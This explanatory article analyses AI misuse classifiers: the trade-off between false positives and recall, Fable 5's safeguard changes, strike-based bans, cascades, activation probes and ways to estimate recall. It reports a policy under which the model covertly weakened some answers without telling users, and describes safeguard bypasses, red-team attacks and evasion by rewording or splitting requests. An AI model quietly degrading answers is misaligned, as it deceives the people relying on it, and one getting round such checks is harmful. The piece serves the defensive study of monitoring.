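The cost rule shows how a provider could arrive at such a blunt policy. Suppose everyone planning a biological attack asks about biology, and so do 5% of ordinary users. An attacker is then 20 times as likely as an ordinary user to ask about biology, which exceeds the ratio of 10 in the worked case. Under that case's assumptions, blocking the whole subject is justified unless the classifier can tell one biology question from another. If it can, a question about a blood test has a far lower ratio than one about making a virus more transmissible, and the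 provider can allow the blood test question. In June, Anthropic did not yet have a biology classifier it trusted to make this distinction.

*Redeploying Fable 5* sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: clearly benign, probably benign with a small chance of harm, ambiguous (such as looking for vulnerabilities), and plainly harmful (such as building a chain of exploits). The classifiers are meant to let through only the first group. The probably benign requests are blocked as a safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

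A safety margin means setting the threshold well below the scores of really harmful requests. This makes jailbreaking harder, a benefit the trade-off curve leaves out because it treats each malicious request's score as fixed, whereas attackers reword their requests until the score drops. With a margin, a jailbreak that lowers the score a little only gets the attacker material from the margin, which was probably harmless anyway. Attackers need a much stronger jailbreak to reach the harmful material. However, the margin also blocks legitimate users whose requests fall within it.

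### Complaints, and limits that users could not see

Complaints began within hours of the launch. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Most of the anger was instead about a policy disclosed in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. Fable 5 would weaken its answers to some requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. The company was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology,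 called the policy "secret sabotage". Critics, including AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, objected that a user could receive a deliberately poor answer and take it for the model's best.

Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the safeguard visible. A change dated 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) replaces the hidden limits with a fallback to an Opus model.

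In a statement quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic said it hid the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. It said an invisible one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. The company warned that visible limits would be easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

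A notice after every block shows an attacker which wordings fail. But the hidden version made each false positive more harmful, even though it made false positives rarer. A legitimate researcher who gets a visible fallback can rephrase, use another model or complain. A covertly weakened answer removes those options, and the researcher may build on the bad advice.

### A reported bypass and a stricter cyber classifier

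On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic, the bypass led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic regarded the bypass as minor and said it unlocked only routine defensive work, but still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

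The new classifier also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often.

The consequences of a miss for Anthropic itself probably explain this change better than the risk of cyberattacks does, although the company presents the classifier purely as a safety measure. A miss had just left Anthropic without its best public model for almost three weeks. The response from regulators and the press can hurt a provider badly even when the danger is low. Judged only by the harm that the answers could do, the change looks like a poor trade, because a miss does almost no harm when other available models give the same answer, while the additional false flags affect ordinary programmers.

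In July Anthropic also published a detailed list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. Such a list makes the error rates easier to interpret, because users can see which blocks are mistakes and which are policy.

### Loosening the biology classifier

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a retrained version that added exemptions for everyday health questions. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model.

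The figure also suggests how much the launch policy overblocked, since two months later Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer most of the biology requests it had turned away. Anthropic had expected to overblock and wrote that the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the update helped patients and students much more than it helped professional biologists.

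The blocking safeguards were still "intentionally broad" in the autumn, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers the later Fable 5.1. The page tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity. It gives no false positive rates but says that, as of September 2026, they were lowest for the classifiers that cover biology, distillation and AI development. To discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that these three classifiers refuse before the model has written anything, while similar refusals in other categories are free. A biologist flagged by mistake may therefore pay for the refused request as well as for the weaker model's answer.

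### What Anthropic published about recall

Each of these changes affected the false positive rate. Anthropic always said whether the rate rose or fell, and sometimes by how much. It published less about the share of misuse detected.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Evidence about recall in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with broad classifiers | External bug bounty of over 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak; an outside partner's harmful single-turn cyber requests all failed |
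| 30 June | Stricter cyber classifier | Blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | "Would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content |

None of the three announcements gives an overall recall. The strongest evidence comes from the launch, where the partner's requests failed whether or not they used one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. This is perfect recall on that test, but the announcement doesn't say how many requests there were. The bug bounty measured how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across the board. That matters a great deal for serious misuse, but it doesn't show what share of malicious requests the classifiers catch. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing.

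The 99% figure is the classifier's recall on a single technique, which the company had trained it to stop. Attackers who use a different technique may succeed much more often.

The August update is the hardest to judge. A higher threshold or a better classifier would have cut fallbacks, but only the higher threshold necessarily reduces recall. Anthropic attributes the drop in fallbacks to a classifier that is better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones, and it rewrote the rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company, so the curve probably improved. But Anthropic's diagram also shows the boundary moving towards the dual-use material, which leaves a smaller safety margin. The update may have reduced recall somewhat, particularly against people who disguise their requests.

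Malicious users are so rare that even a large drop in recall would barely change the number of flags, so the 85% doesn't settle the question. Anthropic could answer it by running the old and new classifiers on the same set of harmful requests and publishing the share each one catches, much as its researchers compared guarded and unguarded models in 2025. Attackers would learn little from one overall rate for each classifier, though detailed figures for each topic might help them decide where to probe.

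### Delaying the release

A provider that finds every available threshold unacceptable can delay release until it has a better classifier. In June Anthropic chose not to delay Fable 5, and there is a good argument for that decision. A biologist who gets Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 is no worse off than if Fable 5 had not come out, and people in most other fields get the new model. But this argument leaves out the attackers that even broad classifiers miss, who could not misuse the model if it were withheld from the public.

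Delaying a model's release in effect blocks every user, which puts it at the far end of the curve, with a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%. The cost rule gives a rough idea of when delay is justified. The detector in the main example misses 10% of malicious accounts, so an account it has not flagged still has about a tenth of its original odds of being malicious. Withholding the model from unflagged users as well makes sense only if a miss is more than about a million times as harmful as one legitimate user going without the model for the same period. With a recall of 99%, a miss would have to be about ten million times as harmful. Misses do more harm when the model is more capable, so a classifier that was good enough for the last model may not be good enough for the next.

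Anthropic gave much the same reason for delaying releases in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that companies need to slow AI development enough to proceed safely, but that stopping it altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. In a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he writes that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

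This pause is separate from the six weeks in Johnson's title. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay of at least six weeks applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building the next model. It is mainly meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. In the essay, Anthropic's CEO also announces an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, but neither measure concerns false positives.

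Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic can lose its lead if it delays a release for long. The delay may also keep a dangerous ability from attackers only until a competitor releases a similar model, perhaps with weaker classifiers. The passage on the release pause gives no figure for the standard that the classifiers failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell how much recall Anthropic is waiting for, or how many legitimate requests it would be willing to block to get it.

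## From a single alarm to an account ban: combining evidence

In the main example, with 100 malicious accounts among 10 million, a flagged account has less than a 1% chance of being malicious. To get better evidence before banning anyone, a provider has to combine several flags, several detectors, or a detector and a human reviewer.

### How false flags pile up

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), whose lead authors are Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei, is the sequel to Sharma and colleagues' 2025 paper. It describes a system that flagged 0.05% of exchanges with Claude, or one in 2,000, counting a user's request and the model's answer as one exchange. Nearly all of these flags presumably fell on people who meant no harm.

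If a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of innocent exchanges and its errors are independent, an innocent user with 1,000 exchanges has about a 61% chance of never triggering a flag (0.9995^1,000). The detector therefore flags about 39% of such users at least once.

Suppose the provider acts only after three flags, and innocent users receive an average of 0.5 false flags per 1,000 exchanges. Over 1,000 exchanges, about 60.6% of innocent users would receive no flags, 30.3% would receive one and 7.6% would receive two. About 1.4% would receive three or more.

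| Exchanges per innocent user | At least one flag | At least three flags | At least five flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.002% | Nearly 0% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 88% | 56% |

Among 10 million users with 1,000 exchanges each, 1.4% is about 144,000 innocent people, compared with at most 100 malicious ones. A five-flag rule would reduce the number of innocent people to about 1,700.

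Old flags have to expire because, as the bottom row shows, most heavy users eventually reach the threshold if the count never resets. If users spread their 1,000 exchanges over 50 weeks and the provider counts only flags from the same week, the share of innocent users who ever reach three flags falls from 1.4% to about 7 in a million, or 70 people.

These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors cluster. If the same 0.05% of exchanges were falsely flagged, but all of them came from the 1% of users whose ordinary work resembles misuse, each of those users would collect about 50 flags in 1,000 exchanges, and raising the limit from three flags to five would not protect them.

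### Attackers who send few requests

A three-flag rule also lets an attacker collect two flags without being banned. The table assumes that the detector has a 50% chance of catching each harmful request, independent of the others.

| Harmful requests sent | Chance of at least one flag | Chance of at least three flags |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0% |
| 3 | 88% | 13% |
| 5 | 97% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 95% |

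An attacker who needs only two answers cannot reach three flags, so the rule's recall for that attacker is zero. If the provider also blocks each flagged response, the attacker has a one in four chance of getting both answers on the first attempt. But the attacker can reword a blocked request and try again, and switch to a new account after the second flag.

An attacker can also spread a project over many sessions that each look harmless. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared ways of detecting this on 336 test scenarios. A detector that judged each session separately had a precision of 96.2% but a recall of 44.6%. The paper's own method, also called Magnet, keeps an inventory of the attack components the model has produced for each user, such as a login form that captures passwords and an email template. It flags the user once the inventory holds enough components of a known attack.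 It had a recall of 75% and a precision of about 95%.

Magnet records each component only once, so a misreading that recurs in every session counts only once against the user. However, the precision figure comes from a test set with many attacks. If half of the scenarios were attacks, the results imply a false positive rate of about 3.6%, and at the main example's base rate only about one flag in 5,000 would be correct. Isak and Dressman also assume that the attacker stays on one account, and suggest that future versions could link accounts by payment details or device.

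### Two-stage detection

A cascade runs a classifier that uses little compute on all traffic, then runs a more accurate one that uses more compute on whatever the first one flags. If the first classifier flags 10% of a million exchanges, the second checks those 100,000, and the provider blocks only the ones that both flag. The other 900,000 go through after a single check.

The first classifier, which uses less compute, can produce many false positives because its flags lead only to another check. Its threshold can therefore be low enough to catch almost all misuse. This matters because the second classifier checks only what the first one flags. If the first classifier catches 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 89%.

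In the two-stage version that Sharma and colleagues built, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. Screening a million exchanges therefore took as much compute as running the second classifier on about 433,000 of them, less than half of what it would take to run it on all of them.

The final system replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the numbers the model already computes internally while it writes its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

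Anthropic tested this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, meaning it scored live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags, so the system cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated.

Sharma and colleagues also paid people to attack each version with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

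| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers, as in 2025 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

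The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single classifier. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Attackers found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find.

There is only weak evidence that the final system is harder to break than the two-stage cascade. At the cascade's rate, we would expect 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck. The probe also didn't reduce false positives, since the final system flagged slightly more traffic than the cascade. Sharma and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% they reported in 2025, but their newer build of the 2025 design flagged only 0.073%. Most of that improvement therefore probably came from something other than the probe or the cascade.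 The new design did clearly reduce the cost.

Other developers are building similar probes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one that caught 93.1% of harmful passages in a test of agents' work, with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign sessions. A separate language model reading the text caught 72.7% at the same limit. A 5% false positive rate would be far too high to justify a ban, but it is close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalated.

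### Multiplying the evidence

The likelihood ratio gives a general way to combine signals. If two signals are independent among malicious accounts and also among legitimate ones, their ratios multiply:

odds after both signals = odds before × ratio of signal 1 × ratio of signal 2

In the main example, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 900 and leaves the odds that an account is malicious at about 1 to 111. If a second, independent detector with the same error rates also flags the account, the odds rise to about 8 to 1, or an 89% chance. The first detector flags 90 malicious accounts and 10,000 legitimate ones, and the second flags 81 of those 90 and only 10 of those 10,000.

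Now suppose that the two detectors tend to make the same mistakes, and the second flags half of the legitimate accounts that the first flagged. It still flags 81 malicious accounts, but now also 5,000 legitimate ones, so the chance that a doubly flagged account is malicious is 1.6% instead of 89%. The second flag multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and multiplying 900 by 900 would overstate the combined evidence by a factor of 500. When signals are dependent, the formula is correct only if the ratio for signal 2 is measured among accounts that already have signal 1.

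Detectors trained on similar data will probably make the same mistakes, and a single detector will certainly repeat its own from one message to the next. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations so that staff can look for patterns. The paper reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged whole groups of conversations, including requests for résumé advice, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons. Someone who asks for ten revisions of one résumé might get ten flags, but together they would be hardly better evidence of misuse than one.

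A second signal adds more evidence when its errors differ from the first's. Sharma and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and that pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. But they measured these correlations on jailbreak attempts, so the correlations don't show how often the probe and the classifier would wrongly flag the same innocent person. The probe alone also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

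Unflagged exchanges are evidence too. Suppose an attacker's exchanges set off the detector 2% of the time and an innocent user's 0.05%. Each flag multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 40, and each unflagged exchange multiplies them by about 0.98. Three flags in 100 exchanges therefore multiply the odds by about 9,500. Three flags in 1,000 exchanges divide them by about 5,000, because an attacker of this kind would have collected around 20. That reasoning would spare many heavy users, but an attacker could exploit it by padding an account with harmless chat, so a provider can't safely give harmless traffic its full weight as evidence.

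*A Network Security Classification Game* relates this calculation to simple counting rules. It models a defender who observes an attacker and must decide whether they are a spy or a spammer. If the number of observations is fixed, the best likelihood-ratio test reduces to counting attacks of one kind and comparing the count with a threshold. If the defender can stop at any time, the best response is a sequential probability ratio test, which updates the ratio after each observation and ends when the evidence is strong enough either way. A strike rule therefore summarizes the evidence reasonably well when the strikes are independent.

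### OpenAI's escalation rules

OpenAI publishes some of the steps it takes before cutting off an organisation's API access to a model. It says it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. The documentation gives no number for "repeatedly", so outsiders can't calculate how many innocent organisations would reach that point by chance.

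If OpenAI's detector had a false positive rate of 0.05%, a business whose customers send 100,000 requests a week would collect about 50 false flags in that time. OpenAI therefore recommends that businesses attach a safety identifier (a stable code for each end user) to every request, so that it can act against one person instead of the whole business.

When a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI's mildest step is to delay the answer while it runs further checks. After a "high confidence" violation, it blocks the person's identifier completely, and it says it cannot currently undo such a block. By the cost rule, a permanent block should require much stronger evidence than a temporary one.

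The rules for cybersecurity differ slightly. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary loss of access once suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. If a business supplies identifiers for its users, OpenAI may cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose access. The restriction lasts seven days, rather than starting after a seven-day grace period, and customers who can't wait that long can contact support.

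OpenAI has also used measures short of a ban. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI told users that many recent risky-looking requests could trigger extra checks on every request from the account, including those unrelated to biology or security. New risky-looking activity could extend the checks, so a user who was regularly flagged by mistake might have stayed under them indefinitely. A later version of OpenAI's article, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer describes checks on whole accounts. In that version, OpenAI tells users that a notice alone does not mean it has found a violation.

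With Astra, its most capable model at the time, OpenAI began refusing a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and gave its monitoring systems more context about high-risk users. An innocent user wrongly placed in this group loses some answers but keeps the account. But if OpenAI counted the extra refusals as further evidence against the user, the original mistake could become harder to correct.

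### How long to wait

Research on intrusion detection offers an alternative to a fixed number of strikes. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, which specify how long to wait after an alarm before acting.

The paper derives the best waiting time with dynamic programming, a method for choosing a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. Because the result is hard to apply in practice, the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" policy that looks only a short way ahead. In simulations, this policy behaved much like the optimal one. It did better than m-strike policies, which act after a set number of alarms, and the Bayes policy, which acts on the updated probability that the user is a hacker.

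Simulations can't show how well the policy would work at an AI provider, but the trade-off is the same: waiting gives the provider more evidence but also gives a real attacker more time. The provider loses little by delaying the ban if it blocks each suspicious response in the meantime, but if it only logs the flags, the attacker may finish before the ban.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested whether monitors raise the alarm in time. A monitor got credit only if its first flag came after an AI agent had committed to something harmful but before the agent had carried out the overall goal. All the monitors did poorly on this measure when the user had split a harmful goal into innocuous-looking requests. A late alarm is little use against misuse that can't be reversed, such as data theft.

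### Bans that no person reviews

Tamkin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Anthropic did not take automated enforcement action based solely on Clio's clusters, because some innocent users might fall into a suspicious cluster. Authorised staff first reviewed such clusters. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them.

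That commitment covers clusters, not classifiers or other detection systems, and it doesn't promise that a person approves every ban. In an older statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, Anthropic said that violations trigger automated actions based on rules and thresholds, while people audit the automated systems and decide edge cases.

Current figures also point to heavy automation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each one, the work would take 10,500 hours a day, or more than 1,300 people on eight-hour shifts with no days off. Anthropic almost certainly doesn't review most bans that way before they take effect. The total includes bans for breaching the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, so it is weak evidence of how the company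 handles suspected weapons research. Anthropic's current pages on bans and appeals don't mention the Clio rule, so it is unclear whether the rule still applies.

### How much human review can do

The provider can feasibly review the 10,000 false flags in the main example if that many arrive in a year. The table shows how many reviewers it needs if that many arrive every month and each reviewer spends 126 hours a month on cases (six hours on each of 21 working days).

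| Minutes per case | Hours for 10,000 cases | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 333 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,667 | 13 |
| 60 | 10,000 | 79 |

A large AI company can afford 13 reviewers, and perhaps 79. If the same number of flags arrived every day, ten-minute reviews would need about 280 people. The provider could raise the threshold until its staff could handle the flags, and Pramod and colleagues note that a monitor's threshold can be set this way. But their benchmark allows a false positive rate of up to 10%, and a 10% rate would produce a million false flags on a service with 10 million accounts.

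Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they clear 99% of the innocent accounts and confirm 80% of the malicious ones. Of the main example's flagged accounts, they would ban 100 innocent users and 72 malicious ones, so 42% of the bans would be correct, compared with 0.9% if every flagged account were banned. If they cleared only 95% of the innocent accounts, they would ban 500 innocent users, and about 13% of the bans would be correct.

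A reviewer adds the most by looking at evidence the detector did not have. For example, a reviewer can notice that a supposed student's story keeps changing over an account's history, or that 50 accounts are sending the same prompt. Reviewers can also quickly dismiss obvious misreadings, such as a Dungeons & Dragons character mistaken for a threat.

Intent is much harder to judge. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't definitively determine what a user intends or see what happens outside the conversation, and a human reading the same text has the same problem. Isak and Dressman argue that stated intent is weak evidence, because anyone can claim to be researching a topic for a class, and that tracking what the model has produced is better. This makes it harder to hide an attack behind a cover story. But a company that tests employees with simulated phishing emails needs the same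 login page and email as a criminal, so the record of what the model produced for it would look just as suspicious.

The reviewer of a penetration tester's account also usually can't tell from the transcript whether the server's owner gave permission. Spending more time on the transcript or having a more experienced colleague read it wouldn't supply that information.

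## Measuring false alarms and missed misuse when the truth is unknown

The calculations so far assumed that someone knows which accounts are malicious. In practice, a provider knows only which accounts its detector flagged and what its reviewers then found. It can use this to estimate how many innocent people it flags, but it learns very little about how many malicious users it misses.

### When a flag rate can stand in for a false positive rate

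The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly. With the symbols used earlier (b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate), it is

flag rate = bR + (1 − b)F

In the main example, with 100 malicious accounts among 10 million, the detector flags 10,090 accounts. The flag rate is 0.1009% and the false positive rate is 0.1%, so a provider that used the flag rate to estimate the false positive rate would be off by less than 1%. The provider can count flags without determining which accounts are malicious. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% of exchanges flagged is a flag rate, and its earlier 0.38-point rise in refusals is a similar count. Both are probably close to the share of legitimate traffic affected.

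The flag rate becomes a worse substitute for the false positive rate as the detector improves. If the false positive rate were one in a million, a detector screening 10 million accounts would flag about 10 innocent accounts along with the 90 malicious ones it catches, and the flag rate would be ten times the false positive rate. The substitute also fails in any group where misuse is common, such as accounts that a first detector has already flagged. In both cases the flag rate is higher than the false positive rate, so a provider that publishes it overstates its false positives.

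Reviewing a random sample of flags gives a better estimate of how many are false. If staff check 500 of the 10,090 flagged accounts and find five malicious ones, about 1% of the flags are correct and roughly 10,000 are false. The review takes 83 hours at ten minutes per account.

### Sampling the accounts that nobody flagged

Recall is much harder to measure because nobody has a list of the malicious accounts the detector missed. In the main example, there are 10 among 9,989,910 unflagged accounts, or about one in a million.

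Suppose the provider reviews unflagged accounts at random. If a share p of them is malicious, a sample of n accounts contains no malicious ones with probability (1 − p)^n. A 95% chance of finding at least one therefore requires about 3/p accounts, or 3 million here, where p is one in a million. (The actual number is closer to 2.6 million, because the provider would never draw the same account twice.) At ten minutes each, 3 million reviews would take 500,000 hours, or roughly 300 years of work for one employee.

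The reviewers would also have to be almost perfect. If they mistook one innocent account in 1,000 for a malicious one, they would flag about 3,000 accounts, of which perhaps three would actually be malicious.

The same arithmetic gives the rule of three: if an event doesn't occur in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read or report that an operation has had no complications, because the risk may still be above zero. The table applies the rule to the main example. The detector has caught 90 malicious accounts, and reviewers find none in a random sample of the remaining accounts.

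| Unflagged accounts reviewed | Upper limit on the share that is malicious | Missed accounts this allows | Lowest recall this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 | 75% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 | 90% |

A detector's recall could be only 3% even if its provider reviewed 10,000 unflagged accounts and found no misuse.

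### Looking harder at the near misses

Some unflagged accounts are more suspicious than others. In the invented trade-off table for this detector, lowering the threshold from the middle setting to the low one added 90,000 false flags and caught six of the ten missed accounts. Those six are therefore among the roughly 90,000 accounts that scored just below the middle threshold. If the provider samples only from these accounts, it needs about 35,000 reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six, instead of millions.

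To estimate recall for the whole service, the provider has to weight the malicious accounts it finds. Suppose it reviews half of the accounts in the band and one in 1,000 of the others. Each malicious account found in the band counts as two, and each one found elsewhere counts as 1,000. Typically the reviewers would find three in the band and none elsewhere. The provider would estimate that it had missed six accounts and that its recall was 94%, a little above the true 90%. About once in 250 attempts, though, a reviewer would find one of the four low-scoring malicious accounts, and the estimated recall would drop to 8%. The estimated number of missed accounts is right on average, but almost every individual result overstates the detector's recall.

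Those four accounts score low because the detector doesn't recognise what they are doing, so sampling by its scores won't help much. The provider can instead sample by some other feature. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a sweep through 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. The company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. A sweep like this can find misuse that a classifier scores low, but only in groups that the provider already suspects.

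### Testing on conversations with known answers

Developers can learn little about recall from live traffic, so they usually measure it on a test set of conversations already labelled harmful or harmless. The result depends on where the conversations came from, who labelled them and what counts as one case. The cyber misuse probe that Reflection AI published in November 2026 illustrates this, because Alfano and colleagues reported its results in several ways.

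The probe reads the internal activations of Beam, the company's language model, and updates a harm score with every token (a word or part of a word). The text monitor is a language model, Kimi K3, that reads the conversation and scores each passage. The probe had a recall of 93.1%, compared with 72.7% for the text monitor. Both had thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, which were set aside for choosing the thresholds.

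The 93.1% recall is measured per passage, meaning one request, action or explanation. The 5% is measured per session, and a session counts as flagged if any passage in it crosses the threshold. The paper also gives recall per session, and results for a stricter threshold that flags at most 1% of the harmless validation sessions.

| Harmless validation sessions flagged, at most | Recall counted by | Probe | Text monitor |
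|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Passage | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| 5% | Session | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| 1% | Passage | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| 1% | Session | 80.2% | 64.9% |

At the looser threshold, the probe beats the text monitor by 20 points when results are scored by passage, but by only 1.5 points when they are scored by session. The text monitor misses many harmful passages, but a harmful session contains about nine of them on average, so the monitor usually catches at least one. The passage figures are more relevant to a provider that wants to stop a particular answer. For deciding which users to investigate, the session figures matter more, and there the probe has a clear advantage only at the stricter threshold.

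### What a 5% limit would mean for bans

If every flag led to a ban, a 5% false positive rate would close 500,000 innocent accounts among 10 million, even with only one session per user. Alfano and colleagues intend the probe to step in while the model is still writing, not to trigger bans. The system could then steer the model towards a safe response and let the harmless parts of the session continue.

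The researchers also made some harmless sessions deliberately hard to distinguish from misuse by building many scenarios around dual-use techniques such as penetration testing and network scanning. The same threshold produced far fewer false flags on more ordinary work, as the table shows.

| Test material, at the 5% threshold | Harmful cases detected | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sessions | 97.8% | 2.5% |
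| Sessions from deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Single cybersecurity requests (CyberSecEval) | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Coding sessions by real users (SWE-chat) | None in the set | 0.56% |

The probe was thus about twelve times as likely to flag a harmless session from the deployment data as a harmless coding session. Even a false positive rate of 0.56% is far too high for automatic bans. Among 10 million people with one session each, such bans would remove about 56,000 innocent people. If one session in 100,000 were malicious, only about one flag in 600 would be correct.

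At the stricter threshold, the probe flagged three of the 3,217 coding sessions, and the Kimi K3 monitor, which scored each session as a whole, flagged none. By the rule of three, no flags in 3,217 sessions means a false positive rate of at most about 0.09%. Alfano and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula and get 0.12%. Even a rate of 0.09% would allow about 9,000 wrongful bans in the same 10 million accounts. To show that a detector wrongly flags no more than one session in 100,000, a provider would need about 300,000 harmless sessions with no flags. A large provider has that much traffic, but research test sets are usually much smaller.

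### Synthetic conversations and red-team attacks

The probe raised fewer false alarms and missed less misuse on synthetic sessions than on the deployment data. Alfano and colleagues generated the synthetic sessions with an automated red team, in which one language model plays a user with an assigned goal and another responds, using real or simulated software tools.

Part of the difference probably arises because the probe had trained on thousands of sessions from the same generator. The researchers tested this by training one version on synthetic sessions alone and another on a mixture that included deployment and vendor data. They scored both on deployment and vendor sessions, using a form of AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10% and is scaled so that guessing gives 0.5. The synthetic-only version scored 0.698 and the mixed one 0.836. A provider that tests its detector only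 on conversations written by its own models is therefore likely to overstate recall and understate false positives.

Deployment data can be unrepresentative too. About 45% of the deployment sessions in this test set contain harmful passages, so the sessions were almost certainly selected rather than sampled at random from what people ask an AI model to do. The recall figure covers only the kinds of misuse that the selection found.

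Red-team attacks are closer to what a determined attacker would do, but the results depend on which system the attackers were trying to beat. Shade, an automated attacker made by the company Gray Swan, got past Beam's own safeguards in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts. When Alfano and colleagues replayed those successful attacks, the probe flagged 1,195 of them (93%) before the response ended. Shade had never faced the probe and so had no chance to reword its attacks to evade it, which means recall against persistent attackers is probably lower.

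The attacks covered 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and for 16 of them the probe missed at least one successful attack. Those 16 matter more than the probe's average performance over all attempts to an attacker who needs only one working method.

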